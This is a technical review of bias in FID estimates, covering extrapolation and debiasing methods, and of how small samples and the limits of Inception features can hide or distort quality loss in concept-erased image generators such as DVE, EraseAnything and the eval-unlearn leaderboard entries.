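Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no method of estimating FID from a finite sample is correct on average for every model. In their proof, a mixture of two generators draws each image from the first with probability α and from the second with probability 1 − α.

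In a sample of n images, the probability of any combination of generators is a product of n factors, each either α or 1 − α. The average result of any formula applied to the sample is therefore a polynomial in α with no power higher than n. The true FID isn't a polynomial in α, because it depends on the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of an expression containing α². The formula's average result therefore can't equal the true FID for every α, so the formula must be biased for some mixtures.

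The proof covers any set of models that includes mixtures of two Gaussians. It doesn't show whether an unbiased formula exists for purely Gaussian features, but real features aren't Gaussian. It also doesn't rule out a formula with a very small bias, a point Chong and Forsyth make in defence of their own correction.

### Extrapolating to unlimited images

The correction relies on the bias shrinking in a predictable way. Chong and Forsyth treat FID as a smooth function of averages taken over the images. The errors in those averages are as likely to be positive as negative, so their direct effect cancels, but the effect of their squares remains. This gives:

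FID from n images ≈ true FID + K/n

K is a constant that depends on the model. If we plot FID against 1/n, the points should therefore lie close to a straight line. 1/n approaches 0 as the number of images grows, so the line's height at 1/n = 0 estimates the true FID. Chong and Forsyth call this estimate FID∞.

Two sample sizes are enough to show how it works. These scores are invented:

| | FID with 5,000 images | FID with 10,000 images | Extrapolated FID |
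|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Model B | 19.6 | 17.9 | 16.2 |

Doubling the number of images halves the bias. Model A's score fell by 2 points when the number of images doubled to 10,000, so 2 points of bias must remain, and the extrapolated FID is 18.0 − 2.0 = 16.0. Model B's score fell by 1.7 points, so its extrapolated FID is 17.9 − 1.7 = 16.2. Model A therefore has the better extrapolated FID, even though Model B scored better at both sample sizes.

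Extrapolation also magnifies random error, because it doubles the second score and subtracts the first. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extrapolated score's error has a standard deviation of about 0.22. For the difference between two extrapolated scores, the standard deviation is about 0.32, so Model A's lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

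Chong and Forsyth reduce this problem by fitting a line through 15 scores instead of two. They generate 50,000 images, calculate FID for subsets from 5,000 images up to the full set, and extend the fitted line to 1/n = 0. They use at least 5,000 images per score because smaller subsets give noisier results. Spacing the subset sizes evenly in n worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/n, which puts most of the scores at small sample sizes.

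They checked the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000 images, which they could also measure directly, and the predictions were very accurate. On the 1/n scale, 100,000 images lie halfway between 50,000 and infinity, so this is a reasonable test of the line, but it can't confirm the extrapolation from 100,000 to infinity.

They also recommend replacing ordinary random noise with Sobol sequences, which spread the starting points more evenly. For one face generator, this reduced the standard deviation of FID over 50 runs from 0.058 to 0.044. The improvement tends to shrink as the number of noise dimensions grows. Stable Diffusion v1.4 starts from 16,384 random numbers per image, many more than a typical GAN does, so it may benefit less.

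### VALE and RTD

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how the errors of these methods depend on the number of features, d, and the number of images, n. Their theory assumes that the features are Gaussian, the images are independent, the reference mean and covariance are exact, and the variances and the distance between the means are bounded.

Under those assumptions, the bias of the ordinary FID can be of order d²/n, while its standard deviation is of order √(d/n) once n is larger than d. The number of images, n, must therefore grow in proportion to d² to keep the error fixed as the number of features, d, grows. FID∞ removes the part of the bias proportional to 1/n but leaves a part that can be of order d³/n², so n only has to grow in proportion to d to the power 1.5. These results leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many images a particular test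 needs, only how that number grows with d.

The remaining bias in FID∞ is sometimes large. In the synthetic test with 5,000 features and a true distance of 5, straight-line extrapolation overcorrected and gave an average of −9.13, even though a squared distance cannot be negative.

One of the new methods, VALE (variance-aware linear extrapolation), fits a curve instead of a line. The second-order version assumes:

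FID from n images ≈ true FID + a/n + b/n²

It estimates the true FID, a and b together from the scores of several subsets. With scores from exactly n, 2n and 4n images, for example, both bias terms cancel in this combination:

[FID(n) − 6 × FID(2n) + 8 × FID(4n)] / 3

If the random errors in the three scores are independent and have the same standard deviation, this combination multiplies that standard deviation by about 3.3, compared with 2.2 for the two-score line. Removing more of the bias therefore makes the result noisier. VALE limits this noise by using more subsets and giving more weight to the larger ones, whose scores vary less.

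RTD (relative Taylor debiasing) avoids extrapolation. It works because the square of a random error is positive on average, while the product of two independent errors averages zero. Suppose a feature has a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we estimate the square of that mean from 100 images. Squaring the sample average gives 0.01 on average. Splitting the images into two halves and multiplying their averages gives 0 on average, which is the correct value.

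RTD applies this idea to the covariance. It first uses some images to make a rough estimate of the model's covariance. It then writes the correction to FID as a series of terms, each containing a product of errors in that estimate, and uses a separate batch of images for each factor in a product. It has to cut the series off, which leaves a small bias. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of images RTD needs grows only in proportion to d, and that under their assumptions no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the synthetic test, RTD averaged 4.90, close to the true value of 5.

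### Tests on ImageNet generators

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on seven trained versions of ImageNet generators, including GANs and diffusion models. They made 550,000 images with each. Nobody knows the true FID of these models, so they used RTD's estimate from 300,000 images as the standard and tested the methods on the remaining 250,000. The average errors were:

| Images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | Second-order VALE | Third-order VALE | RTD |
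|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 1.014 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.172 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.149 |
| 40,000 | 0.804 | 0.141 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.079 |

Second-order VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. That could save a lot of time, since generating the images takes much longer than any of these calculations. But either correction removes most of the error. With 10,000 images, FID∞ reduced the error from 3.588 to 0.211, and VALE's error was only 0.074 lower.

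RTD was the most accurate method with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000. Its series works only if the first, rough estimate of the covariance is fairly close to the truth, and 10,000 images were probably too few for that. Third-order VALE also did badly with 10,000 images. The best theoretical guarantee is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for a small sample. Chen and colleagues recommend second-order VALE when images are scarce.

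Using RTD's estimate as the standard could favor RTD. When Chen and colleagues used FID∞ from 300,000 images instead, the methods ranked in the same order at 50,000 images. But both standards depend on corrections, so this comparison would miss an error common to both. Chen and colleagues also chose VALE's settings using other images from the same seven generators, so VALE may do slightly worse on a model it wasn't tuned on.

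In the table, the ordinary FID's error falls almost in proportion to 1/n, as the theory predicts, and drops by about 2.5 points between 10,000 and 30,000 images. If Stable Diffusion behaves similarly on COCO, sample size alone could explain nearly all of the gap between the base model's FID of 16.70 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 14.12 in Kim and colleagues'.

### Text-to-image models and small samples

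Neither Chong and Forsyth nor Chen and colleagues tested their corrections on a text-to-image model. Their generators produce faces, small photographs or images of ImageNet categories. COCO captions describe more varied scenes, so features of images generated from them could have different covariances and therefore a different bias. The straight-line relationship probably still holds for large samples, because it follows from general properties of averages, but the sample size at which it becomes accurate may differ.

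The meaning of "unlimited images" also depends on the captions. If a researcher generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions and extrapolated from the resulting 50,000, the result would estimate the model's FID on those 5,000 captions. Pictures of the same caption resemble one another, so they aren't independent samples of everything the model can draw. To estimate the model's FID on COCO captions in general, the researcher would need to add new captions as the sample grows.

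These studies provide almost no guidance for samples of 1,000 images or fewer. Both extrapolation methods used at least 5,000 images for every fitted score, and the smallest total in the ImageNet table is 10,000. The theory behind the curves requires n to be at least some multiple of the number of features, so with 2,048 features it gives no guarantee at 1,000 images. A researcher could still extrapolate a line from the FID scores at 500 and 1,000 images, but both samples would be missing more than half of the 2,048 directions, and the result could be far from the true FID.

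## Have small samples changed conclusions about safety-trained generators?

At least one paper reports FIDs for the same erased models at two sample sizes, and the two sizes lead to opposite conclusions about ordinary images. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence on 480 COCO captions for most concepts and on 10,000 for a few. With 480 captions, the defence seemed to improve ordinary images, and with 10,000 it made them slightly worse. A public leaderboard from Imperial College London may have a similar problem, but the evidence is weaker.

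### Differential Vector Erasure on 480 and 10,000 captions

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) requires no training and works while FLUX.1-dev generates an image. FLUX.1-dev is a flow-matching model, so at each step it predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should move toward a finished one. To block nudity, DVE also computes the velocities for the prompts "nudity" and "dressed". The difference between them points from nudity toward clothing.

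DVE then measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt points along that direction. If the result, s, is below −15, the image is heading strongly toward nudity, and DVE pushes it toward clothing by 3 × (−15 − s). With s = −20 the push is 15, and with s = −10 there is no push. DVE should therefore leave images from most ordinary prompts unchanged.

On one collection of adversarial prompts, DVE lowered the attack success rate from 43.0% to 9.9%. EraseAnything, a rival method that trains small adapters for FLUX, lowered it to 21.8%. These are the FIDs of both methods at the two sample sizes:

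| Erased concept | Method | FID, 480 captions | Change from base | FID, 10,000 captions | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Base model | 115.27 | – | 21.32 | – |
| Nudity | DVE | 108.99 | −6.28 | 21.70 | +0.38 |
| Nudity | EraseAnything | 117.08 | +1.81 | 21.75 | +0.43 |
| Church | DVE | 112.60 | −2.67 | 22.17 | +0.85 |
| Church | EraseAnything | 114.41 | −0.86 | 23.86 | +2.54 |
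| Van Gogh's style | DVE | 114.10 | −1.17 | 22.39 | +1.07 |
| Van Gogh's style | EraseAnything | 117.97 | +2.70 | 23.41 | +2.09 |

Four of the six erased models beat the base model with 480 captions, but none does with 10,000. With the larger sample, DVE's lead over EraseAnything shrinks from 8.09 points to 0.05 for nudity and from 3.87 to 1.02 for Van Gogh, but hardly changes for church (1.81 to 1.69).

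These comparisons changed because the extra captions lowered some models' FID more than others', from 87.29 points for DVE's nudity model to 95.33 for EraseAnything's. That 8-point spread is more than three times the largest quality loss measured with 10,000 captions. Large errors are expected with 480 images, because a sample that size leaves more than three-quarters of the 2,048 feature directions without any measured variance. Some of the spread may be random variation, and some may arise because the small sample biases FID more for some models than for others. For example, DVE's images might be less varied, which tends to reduce the bias.

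Two of the scores for 10,000 captions, the base model's 21.32 and EraseAnything's 21.75 for nudity, come from an earlier paper on EraseAnything. The same two figures appear in *EraseAnything++* (2026), a follow-up to that method. If the earlier paper used slightly different software or settings, the gaps at 10,000 captions partly reflect that difference. Differences in resizing or guidance can easily shift FID by a point. If the base model had scored 22.40 in Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' own setup, DVE would have beaten it for all three concepts at both sample sizes.

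EraseAnything's church model scored 3.56 points better than its Van Gogh model with 480 captions, but 0.45 points worse with 10,000. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues presumably computed these four scores themselves rather than copying them, since they note that the earlier paper measured FID only for nudity. Small samples can therefore change which erasure looks more damaging, even if the sign changes against the base model are less certain.

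A larger sample doesn't always remove an apparent improvement. Applying DVE to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved FID on 10,000 captions from 22.94 to 21.03. A setting that erased more nudity improved it further, to 19.66, while CLIP score fell from 31.85 to 31.30. Beating the base model on FID therefore doesn't reliably show that the sample was too small. As with several Stable Diffusion v1.4 models, the edit may have moved the images closer to COCO's photographs for reasons unrelated to quality.

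CLIP score was much steadier, changing by at most 0.19 points between the two sample sizes for any of the seven models. All six erased models scored below the base at both sizes, so CLIP score alone would have led to the same conclusion with 480 captions as with 10,000. DVE's nudity model, for example, scored 0.90 points below the base with 480 captions and 0.83 below with 10,000. CLIP score is an average over images, so a small sample makes it noisier but doesn't bias it.

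### The case for using 480 captions

In an appendix, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues defend the small sample. They acknowledge that FID falls as the sample grows, but note that DVE beats EraseAnything at both sample sizes for all three concepts. This supports DVE's lead for church and Van Gogh, but its lead of 0.05 for nudity is too small to mean much. Chong and Forsyth found standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06 on other generators, using five times as many images. One of the two nudity scores being compared is also copied.

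The unchanged order of the two methods also doesn't show how either compares with the base model, which is the comparison needed to measure quality loss, and it doesn't cover the paper's other methods. For objects, the researchers tested ESD only with 480 captions. It scored 114.69, which is 0.58 better than the base, but we can't tell from that whether ESD damaged FLUX.

Another part of their defence is that they averaged FID over 12 objects, which reduces the noise of a small sample. The average does seem stable, at 112.63 when the researchers chose the concept to replace each object and 112.55 when a language model chose it. But they compared all 12 erasures with the base model's single score of 115.27. If that score happens to be too high, every erasure will look better than it is, and averaging won't help. Averaging also wouldn't remove a difference in bias between DVE and the base model.

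The individual results suggest that something like this happened. When the language model chose the replacements, all 12 erased models had better FID than the base model, by 0.57 to 6.87 points, but lower CLIP scores. Erasing gas pumps improved FID by 2.93 points and lowered CLIP score by 1.60. When DVE erased three objects at once, average FID was 106.94, the paper's best on 480 captions. But a classifier recognized the objects the model was supposed to keep in only 71.7% of images, compared with 88.3% for the base model.

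Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also argue that a large test of nudity erasure is enough because FID on general captions usually varies little between erased concepts, but their own results don't fit this claim well. With 10,000 captions, EraseAnything's loss was 0.43 points when erasing nudity and 2.54 when erasing church, and AdvUnlearn's losses on Stable Diffusion v1.4 varied even more.

Their argument about common practice is stronger. They point to two other erasure papers that used only 1,000 images, so 480 is low but not far out of line. The samples are probably this small because generating images takes so long. At about 16 seconds per image, DVE needs just over two hours to generate 480 images on one graphics card and about 45 hours to generate 10,000. Generating 10,000 for each of the 12 objects would take more than three weeks.

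### A visibly damaged model with an ordinary score

The same paper includes a case where FID on 480 captions barely reflected obvious damage. The researchers adapted SLD, an older method that steers each denoising step away from unsafe content, to FLUX. Its official settings removed little nudity, so they searched for stronger ones. The setting they found cut the number of detected body parts from 605 to 218, but they saw blur, artifacts and a serious loss of quality in the images.

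That model's FID was 117.44, only 2.17 points worse than the base model's. EraseAnything's Van Gogh model scored slightly worse, at 117.97, although the researchers describe no such damage in its images. CLIP score didn't reveal the problem either, since it rose from 30.85 to 31.83.

This SLD model has no score on 10,000 captions, so the failure could come from the small sample or from FID itself. FID on 10,000 captions can detect severe damage to FLUX. When DVE corrected every prompt instead of only those heading toward nudity, FID rose from 21.32 to 41.54 and CLIP score fell to 24.83.

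### The eval-unlearn leaderboard

Mansi and colleagues, at Imperial College London, built eval-unlearn to test erasure methods under the same conditions. The software installs under the name eval-learn. A public ranking, eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, compares 12 methods for erasing nudity, nearly all on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The June 2026 copy gives these scores:

| Method | FID | CLIP score |
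|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 126.15 | 25.83 |
| CA | 126.83 | 26.13 |
| UCE | 129.66 | 27.16 |
| CoGFD | 129.93 | 25.48 |
| MACE | 133.17 | 26.35 |
| SLD | 133.37 | 25.80 |
| SAFREE | 133.61 | 26.27 |
| SSD | 157.90 | 25.48 |
| SAeUron | 196.11 | 24.80 |
| TraSCE | 230.96 | 16.69 |
| Concept Steerers | 236.58 | 15.62 |
| ESD | 242.05 | 21.36 |

All 12 methods have an FID above 50, which is a sign of significant degradation according to the library's manual. That is hard to believe of UCE, which raised FID by only 0.40 points on 10,000 captions in the AdvUnlearn paper. The leaderboard omits the unmodified base model, whose score would show how much of each method's FID comes from the test itself. The *Free Run* mode in eval-learn can produce that score because it evaluates any model without changing it. An older table of erasure results on Hugging Face includes the base model's FID of 16.70,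 which shows that one ESD model, at 20.95, is 4.25 points worse.

A small sample is the most obvious possible explanation for the FIDs, but neither the leaderboard nor the paper by Mansi and colleagues states how many images were used to compute them. The manual gives a default of 1,000, and the example on eval-learn's *Multi Benchmark Runner* page uses the same number. A July copy of the leaderboard has the same scores as June's. The paper describes a later version of the software, from September, and gives no FIDs.

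The leaderboard's other columns suggest that its tests used far fewer prompts than the manual's examples. Success rates on ordinary unsafe prompts are all multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with 50 prompts. The rates for two attacks are consistent with 10 and 12 prompts, and two other scores are multiples of 1/20 and 1/15. If the FID test was cut down similarly, scores above 100 would be unsurprising, since undamaged FLUX scored 115 with 480 images. According to the manual, FIDs from 50 images or fewer are "highly variable and not meaningful."

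Several other things could have raised the scores:

- The setting that limits the number of generated images also limits the number of reference photographs, which adds a second source of bias.
- The software uses the Inception network from torchvision, a general image library, which may differ from the version in standard FID software.
- Resizing may be at fault. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, in *clean-fid*, warn that FID programs often implement it incorrectly.
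- According to eval-learn's *Concepts* page, each method has its own fixed base model. SLD's is a different version of Stable Diffusion, so its score may not be comparable with the rest.
- Some methods may really have ruined the model. TraSCE and Concept Steerers have CLIP scores of about 16, which is close to what unrelated pictures would get.

ESD could belong in that last group too. Its FID is the worst on the leaderboard, its CLIP score is low, and no attack on it succeeded. In the AdvUnlearn paper, ESD raised FID by only 1.48 points on 10,000 captions, but most attacks succeeded. The leaderboard and the paper probably used different versions or settings of ESD, so the difference in results may not be due to sample size.

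The ranking of AdvUnlearn is more puzzling. It has the best FID on the leaderboard, 3.51 points better than UCE's, although it lost more quality than UCE in its own paper. A small sample could well explain this. The top seven methods lie within 7.5 points of one another, and the seven FLUX models moved relative to one another by up to 8 points when the sample changed. The order of the top seven may therefore mean very little. CLIP score, which puts UCE first and AdvUnlearn 1.33 points behind, again agrees better with the larger test.

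The leaderboard's overall ranking combines scores for safety and quality. SSD ranks first with a score of about 0.81, and MACE is second, less than 0.004 behind. If FID counts toward quality, which seems likely, errors in it could easily change which method ranks first. The leaderboard is useful for comparing methods under one set of conditions, but its FIDs can't show how much quality any of them lost.

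### Sample sizes in recent papers

Other papers on erasure in FLUX and similar models also differ in how many captions they use. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers the model's internal activations during generation, used 5,000. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which trains the model with rewards, used 10,000. Together with papers on Stable Diffusion, recent practice looks like this:

| COCO images or captions for FID | Used in |
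|---|---|
| 480 | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, for most concepts |
| 1,000 | *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, SAFREE, DAG |
| 5,000 | *SHIFT*, Farashah and colleagues |
| 10,000 | *FlowErase-RL*, *EraseAnything++*, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues for nudity, church and Van Gogh |
| 30,000 | Yin and colleagues, Tu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues |

All of these papers date from 2025 or 2026. They are too few to show how common each sample size is, but researchers haven't settled on one. Papers from 2026 appear in every row, so newer work doesn't consistently use larger samples.

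The scores for unmodified FLUX.1-dev vary just as widely. Its FID is 115.27 with 480 captions, 35.83 with 5,000 in *SHIFT*, and 21.32 with 10,000 in *EraseAnything++*. Most of the 14.5-point gap between the last two probably comes from differences between the tests other than sample size. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet generators, the bias with 10,000 images was about 3.6 points. If bias halves when the sample doubles, going from 5,000 to 10,000 should lower FID by only roughly 3.6 points, unless FLUX has a far larger bias than those generators.

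Several of these papers don't report how uncertain their scores are. *SHIFT*, *EraseAnything++* and the leaderboard each give one FID per model, without an error bar. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues explain that they used a fixed random seed, which they say ensures reliability, and that error bars would take a lot of computation for methods that need training. A fixed seed makes a score reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with a different seed. Measuring that variation doesn't require retraining, and five repeats for DVE on 480 captions would take about 11 hours.

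Even error bars would not reflect the bias from small samples, which was already known when these papers came out. For example, *Rethinking FID* (2024) had shown that FID gives inconsistent results when the sample size changes.

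## What damage can an unchanged FID hide?

A model can get worse in ways that users would notice while its FID stays the same, even when enough images are scored to remove most of FID's finite-sample bias. The features that FID compares leave out much of what people see. FID also pools images from thousands of captions, so damage to a few subjects barely changes the score, and it doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt.

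### What Inception features respond to

The 1,000 ImageNet categories that Inception learned to recognize include bow ties and seat belts but not people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) computed FID for 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and worked out which parts of the new picture influenced the score most. Those parts were usually outside the face, where Inception had recognized an object such as a seat belt.

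The researchers then tried to improve FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 pictures with StyleGAN2, weighted each one to minimize FID, and picked 50,000 at random using those weights. The generator itself didn't change. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 on pictures of places. Across five datasets, the drop ranged from 42% to 72%. Despite these drops, the researchers could see no clear difference in the images. Pictures with high weights had visible flaws about as often as pictures with low weights.

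When recomputed with CLIP features, the distance fell by only 4% to 11%. Most of the improvement in FID therefore came from matching the mix of ImageNet objects in the real photographs. Even crude matching, based only on how often each category was Inception's top prediction, lowered FID by 8% to 11%.

Safety training could accidentally change FID in a similar way. A model trained to avoid nudity might also draw fewer people and more furniture, which would change the mix of objects that Inception recognizes. FID could then rise or fall regardless of image quality. This may be one reason so many erased models have a better FID than their base model.

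Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also describe an accidental case. Projected FastGAN, which uses an ImageNet classifier during training, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, but its faces had many more distortions. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on a distance based on CLIP features.

### FID and human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison of FID with human judgement. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. The generated images came from 41 sets made by GANs, diffusion models and other generators, trained on four datasets. A generator did well if people often got the answer wrong.

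Outside CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the participants' answers. GANs often had the better FID, even though diffusion models made the most realistic images on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on the fourth, which contained faces.

FID also measures variety, which the participants couldn't judge, so a lack of variety in the diffusion models might have explained the disagreement. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring the variety within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. The disagreement more likely arose because Inception's features put diffusion models at a disadvantage.

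That disadvantage should mostly cancel when researchers compare a base model with its safety-trained version, because both are diffusion models, often with identical architectures. But the features could still miss a change in quality. Stein and colleagues also tested only generators trained on a single dataset, and none of them generated images from written captions.

Podell and colleagues introduced the text-to-image model SDXL in 2023. People preferred its pictures to those of earlier Stable Diffusion models, but its FID on COCO was worse. FID may still have measured the distance from COCO's photographs correctly, since SDXL's pictures may be more polished than those photographs. But because users can prefer pictures with a worse FID on COCO, an unchanged FID is weak evidence that they would be equally happy with a safety-trained model.

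### Changing the features, and CMMD

Researchers can keep FID's formula and replace the network that supplies the features. Stein and colleagues tried several networks and recommend DINOv2, which was trained without category labels on a large, varied collection of images. The Fréchet distance between DINOv2 features matched the participants' judgments much better than FID did. The larger version of CLIP also did much better than Inception, but a smaller version, ViT-B/32, did poorly.

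Maps of which image regions mattered most suggest why. Inception's maps highlighted a single object, and CLIP's highlighted a few main objects, such as the bed in a bedroom. DINOv2's usually covered the whole structure of the picture as well as its important objects. A distance based on CLIP features might therefore miss smeared textures in the background. The DINOv2 distance has a weakness too, because it gives more weight to realism than to variety. A diffusion model with very high guidance still got a very good score even though its images within each category looked much alike.

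Changing the formula but keeping Inception helps less. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) has no finite-sample bias, but it uses the same features as FID, and the trick with weighted pictures worked just as well on it. Stein and colleagues also found that, for any one network, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked generators in nearly the same order.

CMMD (CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy) changes both the features and the formula. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed it in 2024 in *Rethinking FID*. It turns each image into a list of CLIP features and measures how similar two images are with a function k:

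k(a, b) = exp(−||a − b||² / 2σ²)

The result is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The squared discrepancy between the generated images x and the reference images y is:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different generated images, and y and y′ are two different reference images. If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result is about 0. If pairs within each set have an average similarity of 0.60 but pairs across the sets average 0.58, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.04. Using fewer images makes these averages noisier but doesn't push them systematically up or down, so the estimate of MMD² is unbiased. Unlike FID, it also doesn't reduce the features to a mean and a covariance.

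According to *M3-Score*, Jayasumana and colleagues showed that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements in quality, and improve when images are distorted. CMMD behaved consistently in those tests. *M3-Score* objects that CMMD relies on CLIP, which was trained mainly on natural images. This is a serious drawback for the X-rays that *M3-Score* studies, but probably a minor one for COCO.

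*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster image generation, reports CMMD and ImageReward alongside FID and CLIP score. It cites evidence that ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, agrees with human rankings better than FID or CLIP score does. But CMMD and CLIP score both depend on CLIP, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between measures built on unrelated networks. Lee and Pak found that FID tracks variety more than realism on COCO. Their finding concerned the reference photographs, so any measure of distance from those photographs could have a similar problem, even with new features.

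### How an average hides local damage

Even with better features, FID can hide damage to a rare subject because it averages over all the images. Suppose a base model matches the reference images exactly, and safety training then damages its pictures of lakes, shifting their features by a distance of 10. If every prompt asked for a lake, the first term of FID would rise by 10² = 100. If only one prompt in 100 does, the average shifts by 0.1 and the first term rises by just 0.01. The second term also changes very little, as long as the features already vary in the direction of the shift.

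CLIP score dilutes the damage less than FID does. If the score for the lake prompts falls from 31 to 15, roughly what unrelated pictures get, the average over all prompts falls by 0.16 points. In many tests, a drop that small could still be mistaken for noise, even though the model can no longer draw lakes. Adding captions doesn't make the drop larger, because one caption in 100 would still mention a lake.

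Tests with COCO captions can detect damage to common subjects but not to rare ones, which may include many of the related concepts that erasure tends to damage.

### Tests of related concepts

Moon and colleagues designed their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark partly to find this kind of damage. They erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5: celebrities, artists' styles, characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, they took the 100 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, that CLIP rated closest to it. They then generated ten pictures of each word with the prompt "a photo of" and used a vision-language model to check whether the thing was there. Averaged over the four categories, with FID from 30,000 COCO captions, the results were:

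| Method | FID | Related words drawn successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.203 | 59.2% |
| UCE | 13.822 | 53.5% |
| AC | 14.203 | 52.8% |
| ESD | 14.525 | 26.0% |
| Receler | 15.190 | 31.6% |
| MACE | 15.303 | 30.6% |
| SLD | 16.567 | 50.2% |
| SA | 32.572 | 13.1% |

AC and ESD differ by only 0.3 points of FID, but AC's models drew related things about twice as often as ESD's. SLD's models also drew them nearly twice as often as ESD's, despite a worse FID. FID does identify SA as the most damaged method, but it is a poor measure of how much the other methods were damaged.

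Receler, the only method here that trains on adversarial prompts, raised FID by just 0.06 in the figures that Tu and colleagues collected. On Moon and colleagues' unsafe concepts, it depicted related words in 32.7% of pictures, compared with 60.9% for the base model, and FID rose by 2.68. ESD and MACE did at least as much damage without robustness training, so adversarial prompts aren't necessarily the cause.

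Erasing one concept can damage others that people would hardly call related. After Receler erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, only one of its ten pictures for "banana" showed a banana, compared with eight of ten from the base model. The number of correct pictures fell from nine to one for lemons and from ten to one for yellow birds. MACE's sample banana had the wrong color. Ten pictures per word is too few to measure the loss for any single word precisely, but the pattern suggests that erasing Pikachu also removed some of the model's ability to draw yellow things.

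The checker was right about 83% of the time on two datasets with known answers, so differences of a few percentage points in the table mean little. But its errors are unlikely to explain a drop by half.

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared unrelated and similar concepts directly. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts in five groups. After erasing each one, they generated pictures of 10 or 15 randomly chosen concepts and of the five that ChatGPT named as most similar, with 30 images per prompt. Classifiers then checked the pictures. These are their results for objects and art styles on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

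| Erased | Method | FID | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (object test) | Base model | 42.85 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Objects | AC | 45.04 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Objects | UCE | 34.64 | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| Objects | MACE | 43.90 | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| Objects | ESD | 34.81 | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| none (style test) | Base model | 111.10 | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Art styles | AC | 93.95 | 39.5% | 27.7% |
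| Art styles | UCE | 99.18 | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| Art styles | MACE | 91.85 | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Art styles | ESD | 86.44 | 31.3% | 20.0% |

AC preserved other objects almost perfectly, but mainly because it hardly erased anything. The other three methods damaged similar objects more than random ones. After ESD erased an object, the success rate for similar objects fell by about 20 percentage points, while FID improved by 8 points. When ESD erased an art style, the success rate for similar styles fell by more than two-thirds, while FID improved by almost 25 points.

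Wei and colleagues conclude that most methods preserve image quality, but their FID scores are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. They compared COCO's photographs with pictures generated from their own prompts, some of which requested the erased concept. A model that can no longer imitate paintings may produce pictures that look more like photographs, which improves FID. They also didn't test any methods that use robustness training.

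The damage also varies by subject. After MACE erased a celebrity, the model successfully drew similar celebrities 89.5% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the base model. Perhaps removing one face made the model less likely to confuse that face with others.

*EMMA* reports another side effect that FID would probably miss. Wei and colleagues measured whether pictures for neutral prompts such as "a person" looked more like the model's pictures of men or of women. After ESD erased objects, their score for bias toward men rose from 0.005 to 0.014. Both scores are tiny and have no error margins, so they are weak evidence of a real shift. But FID is poorly suited to detecting such a shift, because it relies on an Inception network that has no category for people.

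### Colors, sizes and materials

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods, including AdvUnlearn, on more detailed prompts. They combined 79 kinds of COCO object with sizes, colors and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four pictures for each. After erasing an object, they checked the pictures for everything the model should still have been able to draw.

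The base Stable Diffusion v1.4 model succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for AdvUnlearn, 53.9% for ESD and 66.9% for UCE, the best of the six methods. Three vision-language models gave success rates within about three points of these, so the result doesn't depend on one checker. The damage was greatest for things similar to the erased object. When the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, all the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

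For comparison, AdvUnlearn raised FID by only 0.56 to 1.36 points when Zhang and colleagues erased single objects. The two tests erased different objects, but such a small increase seems to understate the damage to a model that fails on nearly half of simple requests.

These failure rates may be unusually high, however. *EMMA* used the same 79 kinds of object and the same version of Stable Diffusion, but found that ESD kept 87.8% of random objects. The adjectives may explain the gap by exposing damage that plain prompts don't, since *EMMA*'s prompts for other objects were as simple as "an image of bicycle". The base model did almost equally well in both studies, so the detailed prompts weren't much harder in themselves. AdvUnlearn did no worse than ESD, which again suggests that this damage comes mainly from erasure and not from the adversarial prompts.

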